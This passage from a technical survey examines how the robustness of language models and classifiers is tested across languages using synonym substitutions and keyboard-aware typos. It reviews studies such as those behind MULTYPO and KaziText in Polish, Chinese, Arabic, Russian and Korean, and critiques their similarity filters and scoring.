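Many of the substitutes are not synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements from a WordNet attack and found that only about 20% matched the sense of the original word. Another 75% matched a different sense of the word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" could replace "recommend" but "urge" could not. In lists of 30 candidates from the other two sources, they found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense per list for word vectors and 0.08 for blank-filling. They used WordNet to identify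 synonyms, so their counts miss acceptable words that it doesn't list. But Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, used human ratings of single replacements and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning.

The filters that should have caught these substitutions do worst on word endings. Chiang and Lee found that in TextFooler's word vectors, a word's inflected forms tend to lie closer to it than its true synonyms do. A stricter threshold therefore keeps an inflected form such as "recommends" and rejects a synonym such as "commend". Sentence similarity was also highest when only the inflection had changed. When they put an average of 4.4 wrong verb forms per sentence into correct news sentences, the grammar checker LanguageTool reported only about one error per sentence.

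### One replacement, two changes

Suppose a Polish review contains *hotel z sympatyczną obsługą* ("a hotel with friendly service"). The preposition *z* ("with") puts the feminine noun *obsługa* ("service") into the instrumental case, and the adjective has to match the noun in gender, number and case. A dictionary lists *miły* ("pleasant") as a synonym of *sympatyczny*, but both are masculine forms used for the subject of a sentence.

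| Version | Text | What a wrong answer would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *hotel z sympatyczną obsługą* | Ordinary error |
| Synonym, right form | *hotel z miłą obsługą* | Trouble with the synonym |
| Same word, wrong form | *hotel z sympatyczny obsługą* | Trouble with a grammatical error |
| Synonym, dictionary form | *hotel z miły obsługą* | Either or both |

A tester who runs only the dictionary form can't tell whether the model failed because it didn't recognise *miły* or because the ending was wrong. Running all four versions would separate the two effects, though none of the studies below did so. The part-of-speech filter doesn't catch the wrong ending, because *miły* and *sympatyczną* are both adjectives. The similarity filter probably doesn't either, if it is as insensitive to endings in Polish as in English.

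Nouns are harder to replace because a synonym may have a different gender. In the Spanish phrase *la película vieja* ("the old film"), replacing *película* with *filme* also requires changing the article and adjective, giving *el filme viejo*. Replacing one word can therefore alter more of the text than it would in English.

A tester can often look up the right form of an adjective. For example, *sympatyczną* is feminine, singular and instrumental, so the tester can find the form of *miły* with the same features in an inflection table such as UniMorph's. For nouns, the simplest approach is to accept only synonyms of the same gender.

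Replacements from a dictionary tend to have the wrong grammatical form, a problem that blank-filling tends to avoid. Given *hotel z ___ obsługą*, a good Polish model should propose feminine instrumental adjectives, since nothing else fits. In their survey of attacks, Roth and colleagues prefer blank-filling for a similar reason, which is that the model takes the context into account. But *fatalną* ("terrible") fits the gap as well as *miłą* ("pleasant") does, so blank-filling tends to get the meaning wrong.

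### Polish

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, tested three open language models on Polish text. Ranking words by importance with a large model takes a lot of computation, so they used a proxy, a small classifier they had trained on the same task. They damaged the words that most affected the proxy's output and gave the same altered texts to all three large models. Sharing the texts makes the models easier to compare than tailoring an attack to each one would, but it may underestimate the worst case, since a large model may be more sensitive to changes in other words.

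They tried three Polish classifiers and several ways of scoring words, and settled on a version of RoBERTa with SHAP, a method that estimates each token's contribution to a prediction by hiding different parts of the text. Since one word may consist of several tokens, they averaged the token scores. If $S(W)$ is the set of tokens in the word $W$ and $a(t)$ is the score of token $t$, the importance of the word is

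$$\mathcal{I}(W) = \frac{1}{|S(W)|}\sum_{t \in S(W)} a(t)$$

Averaging token scores doesn't make a word's importance quite independent of how the tokeniser splits it, although they say it does. Suppose *sympatyczną* splits into three tokens with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Its average is 0.3, so it ranks below a one-token word with a score of 0.4, even though its tokens total 0.9. Averaging can therefore lower the rank of long inflected words, which are common in Polish.

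The test sets came mainly from KLEJ, a Polish benchmark modelled on the English GLUE. The tasks were to spot unfair clauses in contracts, rate shop reviews from 1 to 5, detect cyberbullying in tweets, and judge the sentiment of two sets of reviews, one about medicine and hotels and the other about products and universities. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used ten perturbations. The table gives attack success rates, averaged here with equal weight over the five test sets.

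| Perturbation | Bielik 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing diacritics | 12% | 1% | 7% |
| Common Polish misspellings, such as *ż* for *rz* | 15% | 3% | 10% |
| Related word from a Polish wordnet | 21% | 5% | 12% |
| Space inserted in a word | 28% | 10% | 15% |
| Letters deleted | 28% | 9% | 18% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 29% | 10% | 18% |
| Random letters inserted | 31% | 13% | 20% |
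| Random letters substituted | 33% | 14% | 20% |
| Keyboard slips | 33% | 14% | 20% |
| Errors typical of scanned text, such as *6* for *b* | 34% | 15% | 22% |

Although Bielik was built for Polish, it scored as the least robust model. However, it also did poorly on clean text, scoring 40% and 33% on the two sentiment sets, where Mistral scored 68% and 66%. The problem is worse for the contract clauses, which have only two possible answers. Accuracy on clean clauses was 54% for Bielik and Mistral and 45% for Llama, and a model that is close to guessing may change its answer after any edit. Missing diacritics changed 22% of Llama's correct answers on the clauses but only 0.4% on the medicine and hotel reviews.

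The wordnet, Słowosieć, distinguishes gender. It gives *miły* for the masculine *sympatyczny* and *miła* for the feminine *sympatyczna*, which removes one common agreement error. But the hotel sentence needs *miłą*, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't describe a step that puts the synonym back into the right case. The replacement they print doesn't need one, because the object form of a masculine noun of this kind is the same as its dictionary form. They changed *niniejszy regulamin*, "these terms", to *następujący regulamin*, "the following terms", after the verb "accepts".

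The wordnet links words not only to synonyms but also to broader terms and to parts of things, and a model may have good reason to answer differently when a broader term or a part replaces an important word. The substitution sometimes leaves the word unchanged, and the study doesn't report how often. So the lower rates for wordnet replacement don't show that these models handle synonyms better than typos. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that damaging important words could make parts of a text unintelligible even to people, but they report no human ratings. They also ran no English comparison, so the figures can't show that the models are less robust in Polish than in English.

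### Chinese

Chinese has almost no inflection, so a synonym rarely needs a new ending, although some nouns need a particular counting word. Synonym replacement ought to work well in Chinese if agreement were the only obstacle.

In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) adapted the English procedure to Chinese. They first split each text into words with the segmentation program Jieba, because replacing only one character of a word like *zāogāo* ("terrible", written with the characters for "dregs" and "cake") would leave nonsense. They then ranked the words by replacing each with an "unknown" token and checking the model's confidence.

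For substitutes, they tried two sources adapted from English attacks and two designed for Chinese:

- HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by small units of meaning, supplied the five closest words.
- A multilingual masked model filled in the blank.
- Homophones replaced a character with another that has the same spelling in Pinyin, the Latin transcription of Chinese.
- Look-alikes replaced a character with one that shares part of its shape.

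Liu and colleagues tested a composite attack that tried all four. It left function words unchanged and, in the filtered version, required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the original and altered texts. They attacked 500 shopping reviews and 500 news texts. They call the news task entailment, but its labels are topics such as sport and finance. Four volunteers then rated 30 altered texts per method from 1 to 5 on fluency and on whether the original label still fitted. The ratings below are for the filtered reviews.

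| Substitutes | Success on reviews, without and with filter | Success on news, without and with filter | Label still fits | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81%, 56% | 75%, 75% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Masked model | 54%, 48% | 75%, 76% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Homophones | 74%, 50% | 86%, 86% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Look-alikes | 43%, 31% | 60%, 60% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Composite | 96%, 88% | 98%, 98% | 3.13 | 2.94 |

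The dictionary substitutes got the worst ratings. Liu and colleagues explain that the models handled common synonyms well, so the attack succeeded mostly with distant and odd ones. In one altered review, "mediocre" replaced "terrible" in a description of a screen's colours, and the model's classification changed from negative to positive. Substitutes can therefore have the wrong sense or fit poorly even in a language without agreement, and in Polish they can also break agreement.

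Homophone substitutions did best with readers because a reader can sound out the text and recover the intended word. One attack replaced *bù*, "not", with the character for "department", which has the same sound. The model classified the resulting review, literally "department good", as positive, but a Chinese reader would still hear "not good". This is a fair robustness test with no close English equivalent, although Liu and colleagues note that characters with several pronunciations sometimes produced a wrong match.

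The similarity filter cut the success of HowNet substitutes by 25 points on reviews but had almost no effect on news, where the share of words changed also stayed nearly the same. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Either the filter scored nearly every altered news text above 0.9, or it wasn't working in those runs.

### Why every method struggled with Arabic

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, trained a model to rewrite whole sentences instead of replacing words. They taught mT5, a multilingual text generator, to paraphrase, then trained it further to change a classifier's label while staying close to the original meaning and keeping the same language. Without the language check, the model sometimes switched languages, as when it turned the German *hilft* ("helps") into the Spanish *ayuda*.

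They tested it on product reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and on tweets in those languages and Arabic. For comparison, they adapted two English word-replacement attacks to use multilingual BERT, dropping the attacks' filters for function words and parts of speech because these depended on English. An attack succeeded only if the label changed and the new text passed automatic checks of similarity, fluency and language. Results were fairly even across languages, except that all three methods did badly on Arabic.

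Roth and colleagues offer three explanations: Arabic is highly inflected and structured differently from the other four languages, their models were trained on much less of it, and BERT's tokeniser handles it inefficiently. They didn't test these explanations separately, but work with Arabic tools helps narrow them down.

*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) took replacement words from AraBERT, a BERT model trained on Arabic, and filtered them with an Arabic part-of-speech tagger. Four native speakers rated 150 altered hotel reviews, and grammar scores averaged between 94.5% and 98% of those for the originals. The attack lowered the classifier's average score from 88.6% to 73.9% on hotel reviews and from 90.6% to 63.6% on tweets in dialect. Arabic morphology therefore doesn't prevent word replacement when the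 replacements come from a model that handles Arabic well.

A larger test had a similar result. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five classifiers on text in which words had been replaced with substitutes proposed by AraBERT. AraBERT itself lost 13 points of accuracy and the others lost 24 to 44. Alajmi and colleagues conclude that AraBERT is less vulnerable to this kind of change. But AraBERT may have had an advantage, because the substitutes were words it already rated as likely in those places.

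Lack of data is a more convincing explanation. The paraphrase collection had about 6,500 usable Arabic examples, against 85,000 to 158,000 for each of the other languages. Roth and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs per language to even this out, but for Arabic that meant repeating the same examples. The tokeniser, which splits words into pieces, may matter as well. AraBERT differs from multilingual BERT in both training data and tokeniser, so either or both could explain its success. Separating their effects would require two models trained on the same Arabic data with different tokenisers.

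The scoring may also contribute to the attacks' low success rate in Arabic. Roth and colleagues judged fluency by the probability a multilingual model assigned to the text, with the same cut-offs for every language. If that model assigns lower probability to ordinary Arabic than to ordinary French, good Arabic rewrites will fail the check. Their German results show that the cut-off isn't neutral. Word-replacement attacks did worse in German, partly because the texts were shorter and each replacement lowered the fluency score more. Scoring the unaltered texts would show how much of the Arabic gap comes from the check. Until someone does that, the low success rate isn't evidence that the classifier is more robust in Arabic.

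### Similarity thresholds outside English

A sentence can get good grammar ratings after a word is replaced even if its meaning has changed. In one example from Alshahrani and colleagues, where Arabic hotel reviews had four labels from "poor" to "excellent", the attack replaced "good" with "excellent". The classifier changed its label from "good" to "excellent", and this counted as a successful attack. In another example, "May God have mercy on Nadine", which Arabic speakers usually say of the dead, became "May God protect Nadine", and the label changed from negative to positive. Both new labels were arguably correct, because the replacements had changed what the text meant.

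Both changes had passed a similarity threshold of 0.80, which Alshahrani and colleagues took from Jin and colleagues' English work. A score of 0.80 does not mean the same thing in the two studies, because they used different encoders (models that turn a sentence into a vector), and each encoder has its own scale. Alajmi and colleagues describe their Arabic paraphrases as preserving the meaning, although they report an average similarity of only 0.39.

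Some similarity scores rank texts in the wrong order, so no threshold would separate good replacements from bad ones. Roth and colleagues cite a French review saying that a new battery was hardly better than the old one. A word-replacement attack changed this to *vraiment bon mieux*, roughly "really good better". The result is ungrammatical and reverses the meaning, but it scored 0.99 for similarity. For the English sentence "I love that it keeps the wine cold", the version with "doubt" instead of "love" scored 0.92, while "In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold!", which is much closer in meaning, scored 0.82.

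Multilingual encoders may be even less sensitive to agreement than English ones. The encoder in the Arabic study learned partly from translated sentence pairs, which train a model to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The English word "friendly" does not change for gender or case, so matching Polish sentences to English ones does little to train an encoder to distinguish *miły* from *miłą*.

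Morris and colleagues set their English thresholds by asking people to rate whether an edit preserved the meaning, and required an average of at least 4 out of 5. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. They advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes when only a few words differ. The Arabic raters had to judge something close to similarity. Native speakers would have to repeat the exercise for each language and encoder. Before that, a tester can try the filter on a few sentences with known errors. If it scores *hotel z miły obsługą* as high as *hotel z miłą obsługą*, it can't catch agreement errors at any threshold.

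## Typing errors and keyboard layouts

Typing errors depend on where the keys are, which varies between languages, though they still seem easier to carry into another language than synonyms because they don't depend on grammar. Many typo generators replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and the standard English layout, QWERTY, gives the wrong neighbours for other languages. An English keyboard has *m* beside *n*, while a French one has it beside *l* and below *p*. German keyboards swap *y* and *z*. Russian letters don't appear on the English layout at all, so a program that uses only that layout must either skip a Russian word or put a Latin letter into it.

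In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the French AZERTY layout to turn *sous-groupe* ("subgroup") into *sous-groume* and *tous* ("all") into *touq*. Both are plausible slips on a French keyboard, where *p* is adjacent to *m* and *s* to *q*, but neither pair is adjacent on an English keyboard.

### How MULTYPO makes a typo

Zhao and colleagues wrote MULTYPO, a program that generates typos from each language's own layout. It covers Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil. The tester sets a typo rate, such as 10%, and the program multiplies it by the number of words in the text to get the number of typos. For each typo, it takes these steps:

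1. It picks a word. Longer words attract more typos, so the chance of picking the word $w_i$ grows with the square root of its length $|w_i|$:

$$P(w_i) = \frac{\sqrt{|w_i|}}{\sum_j \sqrt{|w_j|}}$$

2. It picks a letter in that word. People rarely get the first letter wrong, so the first letter has a weight of 0. The second has 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
3. It picks an operation. It replaces the letter with a neighbour, deletes it or swaps it with the letter next to it, with a 28.25% chance of each. Otherwise (15.25%) it inserts a neighbouring letter after the correct one.
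4. It checks that the edit has changed the word and hasn't undone an earlier typo. It then halves the word's weight, so that the next typo will probably fall elsewhere.

The program treats the letters immediately to the left and right of a key as its neighbours, because sideways slips are more common. It swaps two letters only if different hands type them, since swaps often happen when the hands get out of step. It assumes that the left hand types the left half of the keyboard in every language.

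At a typo rate of 40%, the German sentence *Die Katze schläft* ("The cat is sleeping") gets one typo, because three words times 0.4 is 1.2, which rounds to one. The square roots of the word lengths are 1.73, 2.24 and 2.65, so the typo has a 26% chance of landing in *Die*, 34% in *Katze* and 40% in *schläft*. If the program picks *Katze*, the weights of its letters are 0, 0.1, 0.133, 0.167 and 0.2, so the *z* has a 28% chance of being chosen. On a German keyboard, *z* lies between *t* and *u*, so a replacement produces *Katte* or *Katue*, and an insertion produces *Katzte* or *Katzue*. A deletion leaves *Kate*. The right hand types *z* and the left hand types *e*, so a swap can produce *Katez*.

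With the English layout, the program could replace the *z* in *Katze* only with *x*, the letter beside it. A German typist is unlikely to type *Katxe*, because *x* is two rows below *z* on a German keyboard. The program also couldn't swap *z* and *e*, because the left hand types both on an English keyboard. In *schläft*, it would find no neighbours for *ä*.

MULTYPO also does not alter numbers, since a typo in a number could change the answer to a maths problem. Each language has a list of numbers in digits and words, and the program skips any word that matches or contains an entry. A German list that included *acht* ("eight") would therefore also protect *Nacht* ("night").

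The published software, *MULTYPO* (on GitHub under the research group's account, cisnlp), also allows slips to the row above or below, so its typos can differ from those in the paper. Users can add a keyboard by listing its rows and the keys for each hand, so it is fairly easy to extend the program to a language such as Turkish.

### Do the typos look natural?

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences with typos as natural or unnatural. Half the sentences had typos from MULTYPO, and the rest had naive typos, made with the same four operations but without regard to the keyboard layout. Each half contained five sentences at each typo rate (10%, 40% and 70%). The table shows how many of the 15 sentences in each half people judged natural on average, and how many participants had only a basic command of the language.

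| Language | MULTYPO | Naive | Participants with basic command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 | 8 of 15 |
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 | 0 of 28 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 | 2 of 15 |
| French | 9.60 | 6.67 | 5 of 15 |
| Hindi | 9.40 | 6.67 | 5 of 15 |
| Bengali | 8.87 | 6.20 | 8 of 15 |
| Hebrew | 9.93 | 7.60 | 6 of 15 |
| Greek | 8.07 | 5.93 | 4 of 15 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 | 4 of 15 |
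| Georgian | 8.87 | 7.27 | 9 of 15 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 | 3 of 15 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 | 4 of 15 |

People significantly preferred the MULTYPO typos in every language except Arabic, where they preferred the naive typos slightly but not significantly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their program misses some properties of individual languages, but they don't identify any for Arabic. The largest gap was in Armenian, but more than half the participants there knew only basic Armenian, so that result is weak evidence of what a practised typist would find natural. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the MULTYPO typos in all twelve languages, though not significantly in Arabic.

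The standard keyboard layout for a language may not be the one its speakers use. MULTYPO takes its layouts from Windows, but many people write Bengali by typing its sounds on an English keyboard. *Synthetic Error Dataset Generation Mimicking Bengali Writing Pattern* (2020) explains that these typists press *k* for the Bengali letter *ক*, so a slip to *j* or *l* produces the Bengali letter for that sound. A Bengali keyboard would have different letters beside *ক*.

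Many typing errors do not involve neighbouring keys. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) counted real typos from GitHub and found that people often replaced a letter with one from a distant key, as in "farward" for "forward", perhaps because of how the word sounds. A Brazilian who spells by ear may write *escessão* for *exceção* ("exception"). *LipSpell* (Araujo, 2026), a spelling corrector with separate key maps for six languages, therefore scores sound and key distance separately. It also counts a missing accent as a smaller error than a slip to the next key, wherever the accent is on the keyboard. MULTYPO imitates only slips of the fingers, so it leaves out errors that depend on a language's spelling rules.

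### What typos did to 18 models

Zhao and colleagues tested small and medium-sized models, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, from three families: Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. They tested three sizes from each family, each as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training in following requests. They added typos to the questions but not to the instructions that explained the task.

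The damage depended heavily on the task. On maths word problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from around 40% to around 27% at the highest typo rate. On the inference task, which involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen's score hardly changed at a 10% typo rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. That may be right, but the inference scores also had less room to fall, because guessing gets about 33% on that task and almost nothing on the maths problems.

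Larger models were more robust in two of the three families. At a 10% typo rate, the relative drop in score shrank from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo. For Qwen, the drop was 5.7% for both the smallest and largest models and 8.2% for the middle one. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but didn't make models more robust, and the tuned versions often lost at least as many points as the base versions. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and perturbed text either.

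The next table gives the relative drop at a 10% typo rate for the eight languages that appeared in at least three of the five test sets.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo | Tasks missing from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | None |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | None |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% | None |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% | Maths, general knowledge |
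| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% | General knowledge |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% | None |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | None |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% | Inference |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages with plenty of training data and a Latin script, and that English is consistently among the most robust. The table only partly supports this. Russian had the largest drop for Gemma and OLMo. For Qwen, Bengali had the largest drop, and Russian had a smaller drop than English. English had the smallest drop for Gemma and OLMo but only the fifth smallest for Qwen. Hindi is the only language with a large drop in all three model families.

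The averages also cover different tasks. Greek looks robust partly because its average leaves out maths, where typos did a lot of harm. Bengali's average leaves out inference, where typos did little harm. OLMo's drop in Bengali was probably also small because the model, trained mainly on English, averaged only 20.3 on clean Bengali and had little room to fall. Gemma's score rose by 2% in English, and since typos are unlikely to help a model, differences of that size may be chance.

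Results on a harder maths test are easier to compare across languages because every language had the same 60 competition problems. With many typos, the three Qwen models' scores generally fell more in Russian and Bengali than in English, German and French. Typos in the source text reduced the models' translation quality less when they translated from English than when they translated into English.

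Yu and colleagues found similarly modest losses in French. When they introduced AZERTY typos into one word in ten, six Gemma and Qwen models lost between 0.9 and 4.0 points of accuracy. Removing the accents from one word in ten reduced accuracy less. With typos, missing accents and missing apostrophes taken together, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones in the same family.

### Comparing MULTYPO with other noise

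Zhao and colleagues found that naive typos lowered Gemma 3 4B's maths scores more than layout-aware typos, which take more work to program. They tested the model in English, German, French and Hindi with layout-aware typos from MULTYPO, naive typos, and errors from Wikipedia's edit history. At a 10% typo rate, it scored 53.8 with MULTYPO typos, 53.3 with Wikipedia errors and 46.9 with naive typos. At 70%, the scores were 38.8, 16.4 and 12.0, respectively.

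Zhao and colleagues describe MULTYPO's effect as generally falling between the other two, but in their figures it was the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons. They suggest that models have already seen similar typos in their training data. Part of the gap in maths may also come from the protection of numbers, which they describe only for MULTYPO. The Wikipedia errors don't perfectly represent real typing errors, because they include some words that editors replaced with words of a different meaning.

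In a separate test on Qwen3 4B, naive typos harmed reading comprehension and maths significantly more than MULTYPO typos did at every typo rate, but there was no significant difference in inference or general knowledge. Using the wrong keyboard layout could therefore distort comparisons between languages for some tasks. An English layout produces realistic typos in English but something closer to naive typos in German or French, so a model would probably look less robust in those languages only because the typos were less realistic.

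### Typos in word endings

MULTYPO is most likely to place a typo on the last letter of a word. In Russian, that letter is often a case ending, as in *igroka*, the object form of "player" in the sentence about the coach. When a typo falls on this word, the program picks the final letter 27% of the time and deletes it in 28% of those cases, so about one in thirteen typos in this word produces *igrok*, the subject form. Zhao and colleagues asked people whether the typos looked natural, but not whether the sentences kept their meaning.

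Yu and colleagues took more care over this in French, rejecting any typo that produced another common French word and leaving the first letter of each word unchanged. Two AI models then screened all 4,200 items. Three people with good French reviewed 236 of them, including the 26 that one of the models had flagged or failed to assess, and rejected only three. A similar check in Russian might find more changes of meaning, because it has more endings that differ by one letter.

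Tests on parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, show how typos hide grammatical information. In *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags*, Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023) used 14 languages with Latin script, including Finnish, Polish and Turkish. They altered some or all of the content words by dropping, adding, swapping or replacing one letter in each, and left short function words intact. They describe the replacements as neighbours on a QWERTY keyboard but also say they used language-specific keyboards, so they didn't apply one English layout to every language.

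Damaging every content word lowered the best parser's score from 79.4 to 70.6. The score is the percentage of words that the parser links to the right word with the right grammatical relation. Another version of the parser also received part-of-speech labels, which a second program had predicted from the same damaged text. Its score fell further, from 77.4 to 59.2. With labels predicted from the clean text, it fell only to 72.5, so most of the extra loss came from bad labels.

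Typos reduced accuracy more for finer grammatical labels, which mark features such as case and number (from 83.4% to 65.7%), than for parts of speech (from 89.8% to 77.3%). These finer labels may therefore be unreliable for checking whether a perturbed sentence is still grammatical. The figures are averages over the 14 languages, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more in Finnish than in English. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares also acknowledge that people may not make these mistakes.

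### Estimating errors from corrected texts

A tester can also copy the errors that people actually make instead of modelling the keyboard. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used Czech, German, Russian and English texts that experts had corrected. They counted how often writers left out accents, misspelled words, used the wrong ending, misplaced punctuation and so on. Their program, KaziText, adds errors to clean text at the same frequencies, and a tester can raise or lower the overall error rate.

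The error rate in these collections depends heavily on the writer. Experts corrected 5.8% of the words in essays by Czech schoolchildren, 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech. The rate was 16.8% for learners of German, 4.7% to 11.7% in the English collections and about 6% in the Russian essays from Rozovskaya and Roth. The Czech range covers nearly all the rates for the other three languages, so no language has a single natural error rate. These rates include grammar mistakes as well as typos, yet all are far below the 40% and 70% typo rates in the MULTYPO tests, which are better understood as stress tests than as imitations of ordinary text.

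Náplava and colleagues tested programs for grammatical analysis, name recognition, translation and reading comprehension. In the tasks where they varied the amount of error, performance fell roughly in proportion to the share of words with errors, which they raised to as much as 30%. At equal error rates, schoolchildren's errors and learners' errors lowered performance by similar amounts. They conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types.

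This seems to conflict with the maths results for Gemma, where different kinds of typo had very different effects at the same error rate. But KaziText's error mixes all came from real writers, while the naive typos did not, and the programs tested with KaziText were older and did different tasks. KaziText's results also included exceptions. For example, removing every accent from Czech web-style text lowered a translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points. Czech speakers often leave accents out on purpose in informal writing, so a test that contains only accidental typos would miss a common problem.

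Náplava and colleagues also tested their Czech-to-English system on 2,223 real sentences from users of an online translation site. It scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals, a relative drop of 15%. Training the system on text with KaziText errors raised its score on the originals to 47.0, recovering about half of the loss, and lowered its score on the corrected sentences by only 0.4. The artificial errors were evidently similar enough to real ones to be useful for training.

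### Typos in non-native English

Many people write to chatbots in English as a second language, and their messages can contain both typos and unusual grammar. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the two together in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They used a program called Trans-EnV to rewrite English questions in the style of beginner English learners, covering eight first languages, then added typos with MULTYPO. They ran four models, including GPT-5.2, on six benchmarks.

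On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the clean questions correctly. Typos alone lowered this to 84.9% at a 10% typo rate and 80.8% at 70%. Beginner-style English lowered accuracy much more, even without typos, to between 68.8% for the Arabic-style questions and 73.7% for the French-style ones. Some of this loss may have occurred because simplifying an exam question to beginner level can remove details needed to answer it.

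To see whether the two problems make each other worse, Liu, Yang and colleagues compared the combined loss with the sum of the separate losses. For Llama 3 8B on the Arabic-style questions, beginner-style English cost 21.6 points and heavy typos cost 19.1, but together they cost only 27.1. A question that the model already gets wrong can't be lost a second time. For GPT-5.2, the combined loss was 21.6 points, almost exactly the sum of 16.9 and 4.9. (The paper reports a large interaction for GPT-5.2, which does not match its table of scores.)

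Open-ended tasks gave mixed results. In multi-turn conversations, combining typos with beginner-style English hurt GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 more than the separate losses added together, but it hurt Qwen2.5 7B less. In a test of following precise instructions, heavy typos hurt all four models more than beginner-style English did. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.784 to 0.529 with typos and to 0.643 with beginner-style English. Testers therefore can't reliably predict the effect of realistic learner text by adding up the results of separate tests.

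The study used the same typo process for every language background. A French speaker may well type English on an AZERTY keyboard, and would make different typos from someone using an English keyboard. The right layout for simulating typos depends on the writer's keyboard as well as the language of the text.

### Phones, autocorrect and input methods

MULTYPO assumes a physical keyboard with no software correcting the text, whereas phone users type on a touchscreen, often with autocorrect on. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) distinguishes between typists who can't correct errors, those who can correct them by hand, and those who also have autocorrect. The errors that remain can differ between these situations. For example, autocorrect might repair *Katue* to *Katze*, but it might also substitute a different German word, which would be harder for a model to recognise as a mistake.

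MULTYPO also leaves out languages that people type through an input method, such as Chinese. Japanese is also typed this way, and a single typing error can change the whole word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of *sanka*, "participation". If the typist swaps the last two letters and enters *sanak*, the input method produces two unrelated characters followed by a stray *k*.

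## Scripts in which characters carry different amounts of information

A single Japanese character can stand for a syllable or a complete unit of meaning, while an English letter carries much less information. This is partly why one wrong character can change a whole Japanese word. When a program deletes or replaces one character, the amount of information lost and the likelihood of producing another real word depend on the script.

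### One character in five scripts

| Script | Deleting one character | Replacing one character |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (English) | *judge* → *juge*: not a word, but easy to read | *judge* → *jusge*: not a word, but easy to read |
| Consonant-based (Arabic) | *ktāb*, "book" → *ktb*, "books" or "he wrote" | *klb*, "dog" → *qlb*, "heart" |
| Indic (Hindi) | *kām*, "work" → *kam*, "less" | *bekār*, "useless" → *vekār*: not a word, but easy to read |
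| Syllable blocks (Korean) | *seolmyeong*, "explanation" → *seomyeong*, "signature" | *bal*, "foot" → *pal*, "arm" |
| Chinese | *fēngmì*, "honey" → *fēng*, "bee" | *lǐchéng*, "mileage" → *lìchéng*, "course of events" |

Arabic writers normally write only consonants and long vowels, and readers supply the short vowels. Many words are only three or four letters long, so a one-letter edit often produces another word. In Hindi, most vowels are signs attached to a consonant letter. Deleting the vowel sign from *kām* leaves a real word, while deleting the *k* leaves a sign with nothing to attach to.

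Swapping two letters also affects readers differently across languages. English readers easily mistake "jugde" for "judge" but not "jupte", an example from *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition*. In experiments in European languages, briefly seeing a word with two letters swapped usually helps people recognise the word. *Transposed Letter Priming Effects and Allographic Variation in Arabic* cites several experiments that found no such benefit in Hebrew or Arabic. Korean readers don't benefit when identifying words either, according to Lee, Lally and Rastle (2021), in *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task*. They do benefit when they only have to judge whether two strings match, so the difference may come from how readers identify Korean words. In Chinese, swapping the characters of *fēngmì*, "honey",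 gives *mìfēng*, "honeybee".

### Korean letters inside a block

A Korean syllable block combines a consonant, a vowel and often a final consonant. Computers usually store the block as one character, but people type it letter by letter. A program that edits whole characters therefore can't produce the most typical Korean typos.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, wrote five edits that imitate Korean typing errors and applied each to KMMLU, a set of 35,030 four-choice exam questions. They changed 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question and left the answer choices clean. They also checked how often each kind of error occurs in a large collection of real ones, some of which fit more than one kind. The last column below shows the average loss in accuracy over four models with up to 7.8 billion parameters,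 which scored 47.3% on clean questions.

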